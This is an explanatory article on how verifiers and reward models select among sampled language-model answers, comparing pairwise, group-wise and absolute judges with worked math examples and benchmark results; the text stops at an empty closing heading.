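# Comparing candidate answers or judging each alone: pairwise, group-wise and absolute verifiers for language models

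## Reward models, verifiers and choosing one answer from many

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Two answers by the same model to the same question may therefore differ in their reasoning, and sometimes in their result. Developers use this variation by having a model generate many answers, called candidates, and keeping one. A verifier is a program or model that estimates whether candidates are correct, or selects among them. A verifier trained to score or rank outputs is also called a reward model, because its scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where another model learns by trial and error.

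A verifier can judge each candidate answer alone, or it can compare two or more and pick the best. This choice affects how many verifier calls the selection takes, which mistakes the verifier is likely to detect, and whether the system can report that none of its answers is good.

The benefit of sampling many answers depends heavily on how one is selected. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each; with 250 attempts per bug, at least one attempt succeeded on 56%. Programming tests can identify a successful attempt automatically. Where no such check existed, the usual selection methods stopped improving after several hundred samples. A gap between the answers available and those selected remains on harder tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok,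 Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the runs of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, and found at least one successful run for 98.9% of the tasks. Their own selection method reached 86.5%. The higher figure is a ceiling for the whole field and not for any one model, but it suggests that good answers often exist and go unchosen.

### Four answers to one problem

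A short school math problem used as an example in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates all the basic terms. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with streaming. Netflix costs him $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for buying them as a bundle. The task is to find how much he saves. The bundle costs $16, so streaming costs $26 in all and he saves $34.

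Suppose a model produces four candidates:

- A prices the bundle at $16 and answers 34.
- B overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and answers 42.
- C makes the same slip in different words and also answers 42.
- D forgets the discount and answers 30.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single returned answer is correct. If the user gets one of the four candidates at random, that chance is 1 in 4. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct, so pass@4 for this batch is 1, because A is correct. Over a benchmark, both are averaged across tasks. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) ran an agent three times on each task, then took the average success rate as pass@1 and the share of tasks with at least one success as pass@3. When a selector chooses which answer to return, pass@1 is the chance that the chosen answer is correct.

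If each candidate is right with probability p, independently of the others, pass@N equals 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.25 and four candidates, pass@N is about 0.68, while choosing at random gives an accuracy of 0.25. A useful selector's accuracy falls between these two numbers. It can't exceed pass@N, because no selector can return a correct answer that the model never wrote, but a poor selector can do worse than chance.

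Majority voting, the simplest selector, returns the most common final answer, which here is 42, a wrong answer. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, prefer the name plurality voting, since the winner may have half the votes or fewer, as 42 does in this batch. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) showed that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting converges to a limit that depends only on the model's distribution of answers. If 42 is the answer the model gives most often, drawing a thousand samples will only make the vote more certain to choose it. A weighted vote, in which each candidate counts according to a reward model's score, has a higher limit so long as the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average.

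Instead of taking a vote, best-of-N samples N candidates, scores them with a verifier and returns the one with the highest score. One right candidate can beat two wrong ones if its score is higher. Hariri and colleagues note that only the order of the scores matters, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the winner unchanged. Scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 lead to the same choice as 0.009, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, even if the second set means that every candidate is almost certainly wrong. If candidate A is removed from the batch, plain best-of-N still returns an answer. Hariri and colleagues define a separate rule, verifier-constrained selection, which discards every candidate that fails a check and then ranks the rest. That rule needs a declared fallback in case no candidate passes.

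Verifiers come in three formats. An absolute (or pointwise) judge reads one candidate at a time and returns a verdict or a score. A pairwise judge reads two candidates in one prompt, and a group-wise (or listwise or setwise) judge reads three or more. An absolute judge that reads B alone has to detect without help that an otherwise smooth solution skipped the word "each". A pairwise judge that reads A and B has a hint, because one solution prices the bundle at $16 and the other at $8, and at most one can be right. It gets no such hint from B and C, which share the mistake.

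Kang and colleagues compare how many calls each format needs. For eight candidates, an absolute judge needs eight calls, which can run in parallel. A group-wise judge needs one call but must assess all eight candidates in a single response. A pairwise judge that compares every pair needs 28 calls. An absolute judge must also keep its scores on a common scale, even though it assigns each one separately. Pairwise judging can use fewer calls. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) shuffled the candidates, compared the first two, and then compared each winner with the next candidate until none remained. This takes N − 1 comparisons for N candidates, but one mistaken comparison can eliminate the best answer.

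### What a verifier learns from, reads and returns

The words "pairwise" and "reward model" cause a good deal of confusion, because they run together three choices that a developer can make separately.

The training data may record which of two answers people preferred, or whether each answer was marked correct or incorrect. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) matches each kind of data to its usual training loss, the quantity that training minimizes: the Bradley–Terry loss for preferences, cross-entropy for right-or-wrong labels, and squared error for numerical ratings.

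Verifiers also differ in their input, meaning how many candidates they are given at once, and in their output. A user can decide which candidate to try first from a ranking, or from a score that is only good for ranking, but needs a verdict on that candidate to decide whether to trust it.

The most common type of reward model learns from pairs of answers but scores each answer alone, contrary to the usual assumption that a model trained on pairs also reads pairs and returns a preference. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the default design, in which a developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. During training, the model processes the preferred and rejected answers in separate passes, and only the loss function compares the two scores. At selection time, the model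 needs just one answer to produce a score.

Other combinations exist. For example, *PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), built for mathematics, reads two solutions in one prompt and judges separately whether each is correct. The table sorts the verifiers in this section by the three choices.

| Verifier | Training data | Reads at once | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard preference reward model | preferences between two answers | one candidate | a score for ranking |
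| Pairwise model in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* | preferences between two answers | two | the better one |
| Generative verifier of Zhang and colleagues | right-or-wrong labels | one | a probability of correctness |
| PairJudge RM | right-or-wrong labels, with written reasoning | two | a verdict on each |
| Verifier of Kwok and colleagues | no extra training | two | a score for each |

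### The Bradley–Terry loss and its missing zero

Most preference reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write x for the prompt, y_c for the answer that people chose, y_r for the one they rejected, and r(x,y) for the score. The model gives the probability that people prefer y_c as

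P(y_c beats y_r | x) = exp(r(x,y_c)) / [exp(r(x,y_c)) + exp(r(x,y_r))] = σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, so for each pair it minimises

−log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)).

Now add to every score some quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The difference becomes

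[r(x,y_c) + f(x)] − [r(x,y_r) + f(x)] = r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r),

and f(x) has gone. The loss has exactly the same value as before, whatever function f is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two such reward functions equivalent and describe the ambiguity as a well-known under-specification. They also show that it does no harm in the usual form of reinforcement learning from preferences, because the shift leaves the best policy unchanged, which may be why few people missed the zero. For someone who wants to know whether an answer is correct it matters a great deal, since no particular score can stand for "correct".

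Suppose a reward model gives two wrong answers to one problem scores of 3.1 and 1.2, and people preferred the first because it set the problem up sensibly. It gives two right answers to a different problem scores of −0.4 and −2.0, and people preferred the first because it was clearer. The score differences are 1.9 and 1.6. Since σ(1.9) is 0.87 and σ(1.6) is 0.83, the losses are 0.14 and 0.18, which are small, so the model fits the data well on both problems. But both wrong answers outscore both right ones, and a developer who accepts everything above zero would accept the two wrong answers and reject the two right ones. Subtracting 5 from the first pair's scores and adding 5 to the second's would leave the differences, and therefore the loss, unchanged, but the same rule would then sort all four answers correctly.

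A real reward model scores all prompts with the same network and parameters, so f(x) is not random noise, and the scores may well carry some information about quality across problems. However, the loss does not correct the scores where they fail to carry that information. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero on each prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues mention, but zero is then the score of an average answer, and on a hard problem the average answer is wrong.

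The usual ways of collecting data don't supply the missing point either. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes a common method, which is to sample N responses, take the best as the chosen one, and take the worst or a random other response as the rejected one. If all N are wrong, the chosen one is wrong too. One could instead pair a right answer (y_c) with a wrong answer to the same problem (y_r). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this is still a Bradley–Terry model, though some papers call it something else. Training then pushes right answers above wrong ones within each problem, which is what best-of-N needs, but the score that separates them can still be 5 for one problem and −5 for the next.

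Comparing answers to different problems would put their scores on a common scale, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows such comparisons. When an answer to x₁ is compared with an answer to x₂, the terms f(x₁) and f(x₂) no longer cancel unless they are equal. If enough such pairs link all the prompts, only a single constant remains free, so someone still has to decide what score counts as "good enough". The paper recommends cross-prompt pairs for a different reason, which is that they give annotators more distinct answers to compare.

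Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject all the candidates by choosing an "outside option". They fix that option's score at zero, so a candidate's score is the log-odds that an annotator would choose it over the outside option. A positive score means the candidate is acceptable and a negative score means it is unacceptable, by a standard that can vary from prompt to prompt. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but its creators used it only to discard those pairs. In a test on film-review sentiment, a system that used the new zero point to withhold weak answers returned 70% fewer unacceptable answers than plain best-of-N. On a difficult proof, however, what an annotator finds acceptable could differ greatly from what is correct.

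### Verifiers trained on right and wrong answers

Problems with known answers allow a more direct method. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used it on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems released with the paper. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a verifier to output the probability that a solution is correct, P(correct | x,y). The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues gives the standard loss for such labels, cross-entropy, which is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the verifier's probability.

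Here a shift no longer cancels. If one reads the four scores from the worked example as the inputs to a sigmoid, the loss that came out so low under Bradley–Terry looks quite different:

| Answer | Score | Probability of correctness | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, wrong | 3.1 | 0.96 | 3.14 |
| Problem 1, wrong | 1.2 | 0.77 | 1.46 |
| Problem 2, right | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Problem 2, right | −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

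Training on this loss lowers the first two scores and raises the last two, whether or not anyone compared the answers. A score of zero then means that an answer has an even chance of being right.

A developer can set a threshold on the verifier's probability that an answer is correct. The system returns its best candidate only if the probability is high enough, and otherwise draws more candidates, abstains or passes the problem to a person. If candidate A were missing from Tim's problem, a good verifier would give B, C and D probabilities near zero, and the system would return none of them. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining does neither, answering is worthwhile only when the probability is above 0.8.

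Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier's probability only to rank solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one with the highest score. This improved performance about as much as using a model 30 times the size. The gain grew with the number of candidates up to 400 and then shrank, which they attributed to solutions that happen to fool the verifier. Another weakness was that their labels counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right number through bad reasoning.

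A threshold also relies on calibration, the agreement between a stated probability and how often such answers are correct. The mix of training examples can distort it. Zhang and colleagues always train on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, which is sensible for teaching a model to tell them apart. Suppose the resulting verifier is perfectly calibrated on that mix and is then used on a problem where only 5% of candidates are correct. On the training mix, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an answer is correct. On this problem, the odds before scoring are 1 to 19 instead of even, so the same score means odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of about 0.32. (This assumes that correct and incorrect answers look the same to the verifier in both settings, which is unlikely to hold exactly.) The candidates for this problem keep the same ranking, but the threshold has to change.

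### Verdicts as text

The verifiers described so far output only a number. A generative verifier keeps the language model's ability to write text. In Zhang and colleagues' simplest version, the prompt contains the problem and one solution, then asks whether the answer is correct, yes or no. The score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" as the next token, and training teaches the model to produce the right word. Best-of-N can use this probability to choose between two solutions that both get a "Yes", such as one at 0.95 and another at 0.55.

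The fuller version writes out a step-by-step check of the solution before answering. Since a written check can be wrong, the authors sample 32 of them and average the probabilities of "Yes". On a solution to Tim's problem with candidate B's mistake, a conventional verifier that outputs only a number gave a correctness score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated that the bundle should cost $16 and gave 0.0015. This is a single example chosen by the authors, but it shows that a verifier built to reject wrong answers can still score one as almost certainly correct. On the GSM8K test problems, using the generative verifier to choose among 16 candidates from Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%.

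Kwok and colleagues extend the same idea from two words to a scale of 20 levels, without training. A verifier that names a single level often gives two attempts the same one, as happened in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. They instead average all the levels, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model is evenly split between levels 14 and 15, the attempt scores 14.5 and beats one that gets a firm 14. Each attempt receives its own score, but the prompt shows the verifier both attempts together, so each score can depend on the other attempt.

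## PairJudge RM: two solutions judged side by side

PairJudge RM is an early system that compares solutions to a math problem to find the correct answer, not just the one people would like best. Liu, Yao and colleagues released it in January 2025, originally as Pairwise RM. Its judge writes out a check of two solutions together, then gives each one an absolute label, so it can accept one or reject both.

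Under the prompt's instructions, the judge must first extract the two final answers. If they differ, it cannot judge both correct. It must then check each solution step by step, giving the evidence about each step before judging it. Suggested checks include recalculating key steps and comparing similar steps in the two solutions to find discrepancies. The prompt also includes a warning that both solutions may be wrong.

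One of Liu and colleagues' examples asks for the perimeter of a regular hexagon made of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches. The first solution calculates that each side is 7 inches and gives the hexagon's perimeter as 42 inches. The second multiplies 21 by six to get 126, which also counts the sides inside the hexagon. Comparing the solutions shows the judge which step to check, because they differ in how they get from the triangle's perimeter to the hexagon's. The judge accepts the first solution and rejects the second.

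### The knockout

A judge that reads two solutions needs a schedule to choose among 64. Tournaments already existed for this purpose: *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) used one for instruction following, with a single model writing the answers and judging them. Liu and colleagues added written reasoning and a rule that keeps candidates with the same answer apart. Their knockout works as follows:

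1. Put all candidates with the same final answer in one team.
2. Pair candidates from different teams, as far as possible.
3. Have the judge label both solutions in each pair. If it accepts only one, that one advances. If it accepts both, a random draw decides. If it rejects both, both are out.
4. Repeat with the remaining candidates until only one is left, or until all those left share an answer.

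Opponents always have different final answers, so at most one can be right, unless the grouping missed two ways of writing the same number. When the judge accepts both, it has almost certainly accepted a wrong answer, but the knockout hides this contradiction by picking a winner at random.

The cable problem from the previous section illustrates the rules. Candidate A gives the right answer, 34; B and C both answer 42; D answers 30. Suppose the first round pairs A with B and C with D, and the judge makes no mistakes. A advances, C and D are both eliminated, and the knockout returns A after two calls. Majority voting would have returned 42. If the first round pairs A with D instead, B and C cannot be paired with each other, so they stay in the pool and A has to beat them one after the other, for three calls in total.

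Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects A in the match against B and correctly rejects the other three, so no candidates remain. The published algorithm returns the last remaining candidate and has no rule for an empty pool. A developer has to add one, such as abstaining, drawing more candidates or falling back on a vote. Abstaining seems the natural choice, since the judge has rejected every candidate.

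The knockout can return a wrong answer even when the judge makes no mistakes. If A was never in the batch, the remaining candidates, B, C and D, are all wrong. The judge correctly rejects B and D, while C has no opponent and skips the round. C is then the only candidate left, so the knockout returns its answer, 42, even though C was never judged.

This can happen in large batches too. Suppose more than half of the candidates share one wrong answer and the judge rejects everything it reads. Each match removes at most one candidate from this majority and at least one from outside it, so the others run out first and the wrong answer wins, just as it would under majority voting. If all the candidates agree from the start, no match takes place. The judge can give a verdict on the winner, but a developer has to ask for it separately.

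For 64 candidates, the knockout needs at most 63 calls, while comparing every pair would take 2,016. The matches within a round can run in parallel, but each round has to wait for the one before. *GenSelect* (2025), which describes a rival method, notes that knockouts reduce computation but increase latency, and Liu and colleagues name inference time as their system's main limitation. A correct answer also risks being mislabeled in every round. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), a later system with a similar knockout, samples its judge several times per match and takes the majority verdict.

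### The 432,000 training judgements

Liu and colleagues started with NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions, and cut it to about 426,000. They removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which a model can get right by guessing, and proofs, which are hard to check automatically. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, generated 24 candidate solutions for each problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, then compared the candidates in pairs in knockout tournaments and wrote out its reasoning for every match.

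To limit the cost, they ran a knockout only where some of the 24 candidates were right and some were wrong. This produced 343,000 tournaments and 2.2 million judgements. Gemini labelled both solutions correctly in 1.3 million of these, or about 59%. They discarded the rest, along with responses that did not follow the instructions, and kept 432,000. Using Gemini cost about $2,000. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to reproduce the judgements, which took about a day on eight H100 processors.

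The training set kept only the Gemini judgements that matched the known answers, so wrong labels did not reach the judge, though faulty reasoning that led to a right label could. This filter probably also removed many of the hardest comparisons, since Gemini would tend to get those wrong. The training set also excludes every problem on which all 24 of Llama's attempts failed, although a verifier most needs to reject answers when every candidate is wrong. The judge could still learn from pairs of wrong solutions, but only on problems where the same batch contained a right one.

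### Results on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench

Liu and colleagues tested the system on MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems, and on the harder OlympiadBench. Three models generated the candidates, in batches of 16, 32 and 64. The competing selectors included outcome reward models, which give a whole solution one score, and process reward models, which score each step and average the results. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, and its last two columns are averages over all three models and batch sizes.

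| Selector | MATH-500, 64 from Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500, 64 from Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500, 64 from Llama-3.1-70B | MATH-500 average | OlympiadBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 42.0 | 73.6 | 59.2 | 58.3 | 24.6 |
| Pairwise preference model, no written reasoning | 49.0 | 75.6 | 60.2 | 62.4 | 27.8 |
| Best outcome reward model (EurusRM-7B) | 53.4 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 30.0 |
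| Best process reward model (RLHFlow-8B-LLaMA-Data) | 56.0 | 76.5 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 28.1 |
| Majority voting | 58.8 | 78.0 | 73.6 | 69.4 | 32.8 |
| PairJudge RM with knockout | 65.6 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 73.0 | 33.9 |

PairJudge RM's reported average gains of 6.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.9 on OlympiadBench are over the best scoring model and leave out majority voting. Voting needs no verifier, and on average it beat every scoring model on both benchmarks. PairJudge RM leads voting by 3.6 points on MATH-500, or 18 problems in 500. That lead is fairly solid, since PairJudge RM came first in all nine combinations of model and batch size. On OlympiadBench it leads by only 1.1 points, and voting won two of the nine combinations.

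PairJudge RM gained more from extra candidates than the scoring models did. When the number of candidates from Llama-3.1-8B increased from 16 to 64, PairJudge RM's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 61.0% to 65.6%, while the best process reward model's rose from 55.5% to 56.0%.

Liu and colleagues also split the MATH-500 problems into four groups by difficulty, measured as the share of wrong answers among 64 candidates. PairJudge RM beat one outcome and one process reward model in every group except the easiest. On the hardest half of the problems, its accuracy was 40% to 60% higher in relative terms. The absolute gain is smaller. For example, going from solving 20% of such problems to 30% is a relative gain of 50% but a rise of only 10 percentage points. The breakdown also leaves out majority voting, the strongest competitor overall. Still, the gain is useful because it comes on problems where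 right answers are scarce, whereas nearly any selector will do on the easiest ones.

Some of PairJudge RM's lead over voting probably comes from the judge's own skill at mathematics. It is fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, which solves 73.6% of MATH-500 in one attempt. When it chose among 64 candidates from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 65.6%, so giving the problems directly to Qwen would have worked better. When the candidates came from Qwen, the lead over voting shrank to 2.4 points. The result with candidates from Llama-3.1-70B is more impressive, because PairJudge RM reached 77.4%, higher than either Qwen or Llama-3.1-70B scored in one attempt.

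Better scoring models can also close the gap. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), published in the same month, tested new process reward models against an open language model that compared solutions in a single-elimination tournament. Each method chose among eight candidates from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The tournament averaged 67.6% over seven benchmarks, level with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and behind the 72-billion-parameter one, which averaged 69.3%. The tournament beat both on MATH and OlympiadBench but scored far below both on MMLU STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions.

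### How much the second solution helps

Liu and colleagues attribute their gains to cross-checking, because a judge that reads two solutions can test each against the other. Reading solutions in pairs does not seem to be enough, since the pairwise preference model in the table did badly. That model, from *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), reads two answers and outputs only the letter A or B, with no reasoning before it.

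Dong and colleagues had trained this pairwise model and a standard Bradley–Terry reward model from the same Llama-3-8B base on the same preference data, and tested both on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two answers. The pairwise model scored 94.7% on the reasoning questions and the Bradley–Terry model 86.4%, while the two were within two points of each other on chat and safety. In the MATH-500 test, however, the pairwise model averaged 62.4% as a selector, seven points below majority voting and lower than every scoring model tested. Given 64 candidates from Llama-3.1-70B, it solved 60.2% of the problems, one point more than Llama-3.1-70B solves in a single attempt.

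So seeing two answers was not enough. Written reasoning may not explain the ten-point gap, however, because the two pairwise judges also had different base models and training data. Dong and colleagues' model learned from general preferences, while PairJudge RM learned from hundreds of thousands of math solutions with known answers. Either difference could account for much of the gap.

In a more careful experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the reasoning and the training fixed and changed how many solutions the judge reads. They trained a new PairJudge RM and a critic, a generative verifier that reads one solution at a time, on the same problems and the same pool of Llama solutions, with the same amount of compute. The critic got twice as many training examples because each PairJudge example holds two solutions. They then tested the critic on 8,000 Qwen2.5-7B solutions from each benchmark,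 and PairJudge RM on 4,000 pairs of solutions with different final answers.

| Judge | Accuracy of labels, MATH-500 | Accuracy of labels, OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, one solution at a time | 67.7% | 56.9% | 62.3% |
| PairJudge RM, two at a time | 70.4% | 64.2% | 67.3% |

Judging two solutions together scored about five points higher on average than judging one alone, and the gain was larger on the harder problems. Neither judge was good at olympiad problems. At most one solution in each pair can be right, so a judge that marked every solution incorrect would get at least half of the labels right.

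The paper also compares PairJudge RM with the critic for best-of-N on MATH-500. The critic either removed solutions it called incorrect before a majority vote or ranked solutions by the probability it gave to the word "correct". PairJudge RM beat both methods. Ranking by probability did worse than filtering and voting, probably because the critic's probabilities swung to extremes. The critic gave 0.0006 to one correct solution of the hexagon problem and 0.9999 to another that used nearly the same steps.

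This second comparison is less controlled because the authors matched the compute used for training but not for selection. The critic reads each solution once. In a knockout, each call covers two solutions, and a candidate that keeps winning is checked again in every round, up to about six times in a batch of 64. A critic might close part of the gap if it checked its leading candidates several times and averaged the results, as Zhang and colleagues' generative verifier did with 32 checks per solution.

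The labelling test avoids that problem, but it lets PairJudge RM use a fact that the critic lacks, which is that two different answers can't both be right. A developer could apply the same rule to a critic that sees one solution at a time. Whenever the critic accepted two conflicting answers, the developer would withdraw the acceptance with less confidence. The test does not separate the benefit of this rule from the benefit of comparing the solutions' steps, so the five points may overstate the gain from reading them side by side.

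## Sampling-based search: using disagreement to find errors

PairJudge RM's labelling test did not show how much of its gain came from knowing that two answers conflict and how much came from comparing their steps. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) makes these effects easier to separate by using a selector that judges every candidate alone, then compares only the few that are nearly tied for first. Gemini 1.5 Pro both wrote and judged the candidates, with no extra training.

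### From 200 candidates to one

The selection works as follows:

1. Sample 200 candidate solutions.
2. Judge each one alone, 50 times. Each judgement ends in a yes or no on whether the final answer is correct, and the candidate's score is its share of yes verdicts.
3. If the three highest scores lie within five percentage points of one another and those candidates disagree on the final answer, compare them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and return the one that wins the most match-ups.
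4. Otherwise, return the candidate with the highest score.

(The paper's pseudocode differs slightly and admits every candidate within 0.05 of the best to the comparison.)

Gemini makes each absolute judgement in a long conversation. It rewrites the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, checks it sentence by sentence, lists the claims that look suspicious and tries to prove each of them. The rewriting seems to help on hard problems. In a test on 120 solutions to problems from AIME 2023, an American contest for strong high-school students, leaving out the rewriting raised the share of correct solutions rejected from 7% to 11% and the share of wrong ones accepted from 7% to 12%.

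Checking an AIME solution once takes about 13,000 tokens, so giving 200 candidates 50 verdicts each takes 130 million tokens, which cost about $650 per question at the time. On the other benchmarks, every candidate first got ten preliminary verdicts. Those that scored below 0.2 were dropped, and at most 15 candidates were kept per final answer, which cut the cost to about $200. The comparisons are a small part of the work, since three finalists need only 300 of them.

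### Where two solutions part

In one of the study's examples, the problem is to find how many daps equal 42 baps, if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. Two solutions derive d = (21/20)b. In the first, this means that a dap is worth 21/20 of a bap, so 42 baps make 42 × 20/21 = 40 daps, which is right. The second substitutes 42 for b and gets 44.1.

The solutions agree until the last step, so a judge that reads both only has to decide whether b stands for the value of one bap or the number of baps.

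Zhao and colleagues argue that this matters because models often overlook errors but can identify them once told where they are. They cite *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), by Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues. Tyen's team asked several models to find the first mistake in step-by-step solutions to tasks such as sorting words. The best, GPT-4, was right 53% of the time. The team then marked the mistaken step and had PaLM 2, the Google model that wrote the solutions, generate a different step there and continue. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, against 5% to 22% when they marked a step at random. The experiment shows that a model can repair an error once told where it is, but it doesn't directly show that the model can recognize the error, because nobody asked PaLM 2 whether the marked step was wrong.

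In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested this more directly by asking models to find the first wrong step in a solution, with and without a correct solution beside it. The table shows how often three of the models found that step on PRM800K, a set of competition-level problems.

| Model | Wrong solution alone | With the reference solution | With a corrected version that keeps the same method |
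|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 22% | 29% | 21% |

A second solution usually helped, and for most models it helped more if it followed the same path as the first. Qwen was an exception because it often copied the error into its own correction. The best predictor of whether a model found the error was how closely the two solutions matched. That suggests the daps example is close to ideal, and that two solutions with entirely different methods help a judge much less. The models in this test also had a big advantage because the second solution was based on the answer key, whereas a rival candidate may be wrong too.

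An error may lie earlier than the point where two solutions visibly diverge. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step to look inconsistent can be a consequence of an earlier mistake. Zhao and colleagues' comparison prompts allow for this by having Gemini read each solution line by line, list the disagreements and trace each one back to its source. If the methods differ, it looks for smaller claims that contradict each other. It makes the best case for each side and decides only after these steps.

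A case in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that judging a single solution many times does not give the same benefit. The task is to find the smallest possible value of xyz, given three equations in positive numbers x, y and z. Two sets of values satisfy the equations, with products of 576 and 1/576. Solutions that assume all three numbers are greater than 1 find only 576. Of 128 candidates from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, 67 gave 576 and 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576.

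The same model then scored one of the wrong solutions 20 times alone and 20 times in random groups of four. Alone, the solution got 10 out of 10 in 19 of the 20 runs and averaged 9.95, so fifty more solo verdicts would only have confirmed the wrong score. In groups, it averaged 2.60 and got a 1 or 2 in 17 runs. In one group, where three solutions answered 576 and one answered 1/576, the judge started from the conflict between the answers and soon found that positive numbers don't have to be greater than 1.

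The three higher group scores may also have come from groups in which every solution answered 576, leaving the judge no conflict to investigate. About 14% of random groups would be like this, which is close to the 3 in 20 (15%) that scored higher. With so few trials, the match could easily be a coincidence.

Other systems look for the disagreements explicitly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, had a model extract the claims from three sampled solutions, match those about the same quantity and send only the conflicts to a checker that doesn't see the final answers. In one problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return and another 60 leave, and the question is how many are still out. One solution calculates 30 + 60 = 90, and another calculates 30 − 15 + 60 = 75. The checker only has to decide whether to subtract the 15 bees that returned. Over 4,868 questions answered by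 Qwen2.5-7B, the method corrected 63 of the answers chosen by majority vote and made 29 correct ones wrong. The net gain was 34 answers, or 0.7% of the questions, even though the checker was a larger model than the one that wrote the solutions.

### What the comparisons added

Zhao and colleagues ran their selector with and without the comparison stage. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. The last column gives the number of questions with at least one correct answer among the 200 candidates.

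| Benchmark | One attempt | Majority voting | Absolute verdicts only | With comparison | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 questions) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 | 137 |
| AIME 2024, second exam (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

On MATH, absolute verdicts alone did slightly worse than voting, and the whole gain came from the comparisons. The three leading candidates had an average score of nearly 90%, so the judge was accepting almost everything near the top and its scores were little help in choosing between them. On LiveBench Reasoning, a set of logic puzzles, absolute verdicts instead accounted for 19 of the 22 questions gained over voting.

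Each number comes from a single run, and the AIME gain is one question. Each finalist also takes part in 200 more judgements with the comparison stage than without it, so the experiment measures the benefit of the whole stage, which may differ from the benefit of reading solutions side by side at equal cost. Buvanesh and colleagues did account for cost, and found that, for the same money, judging candidates together ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than judging them alone. On contest mathematics and puzzles, judging in groups of four also reached a peak accuracy 2 to 7 points above the best rival method, but on programming problems all the methods peaked at about the same level.

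A hint about where an error may be helps a model only if it can tell whether there is one. Zhao and colleagues hand-picked difficult pairs of right and wrong solutions from their experiments and asked other models which solution in each pair was right. GPT-4o scored 43% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56%, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length, scored 84.5%, but when it judged wrong solutions one at a time, it recognized only 69% of them as wrong. These models are all from 2024. Later ones are much stronger, but they still fail to choose some good answers. Buvanesh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, judge its own attempts at command-line tasks in groups of four, and its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below the share of tasks with a successful attempt.

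### One right answer in 200

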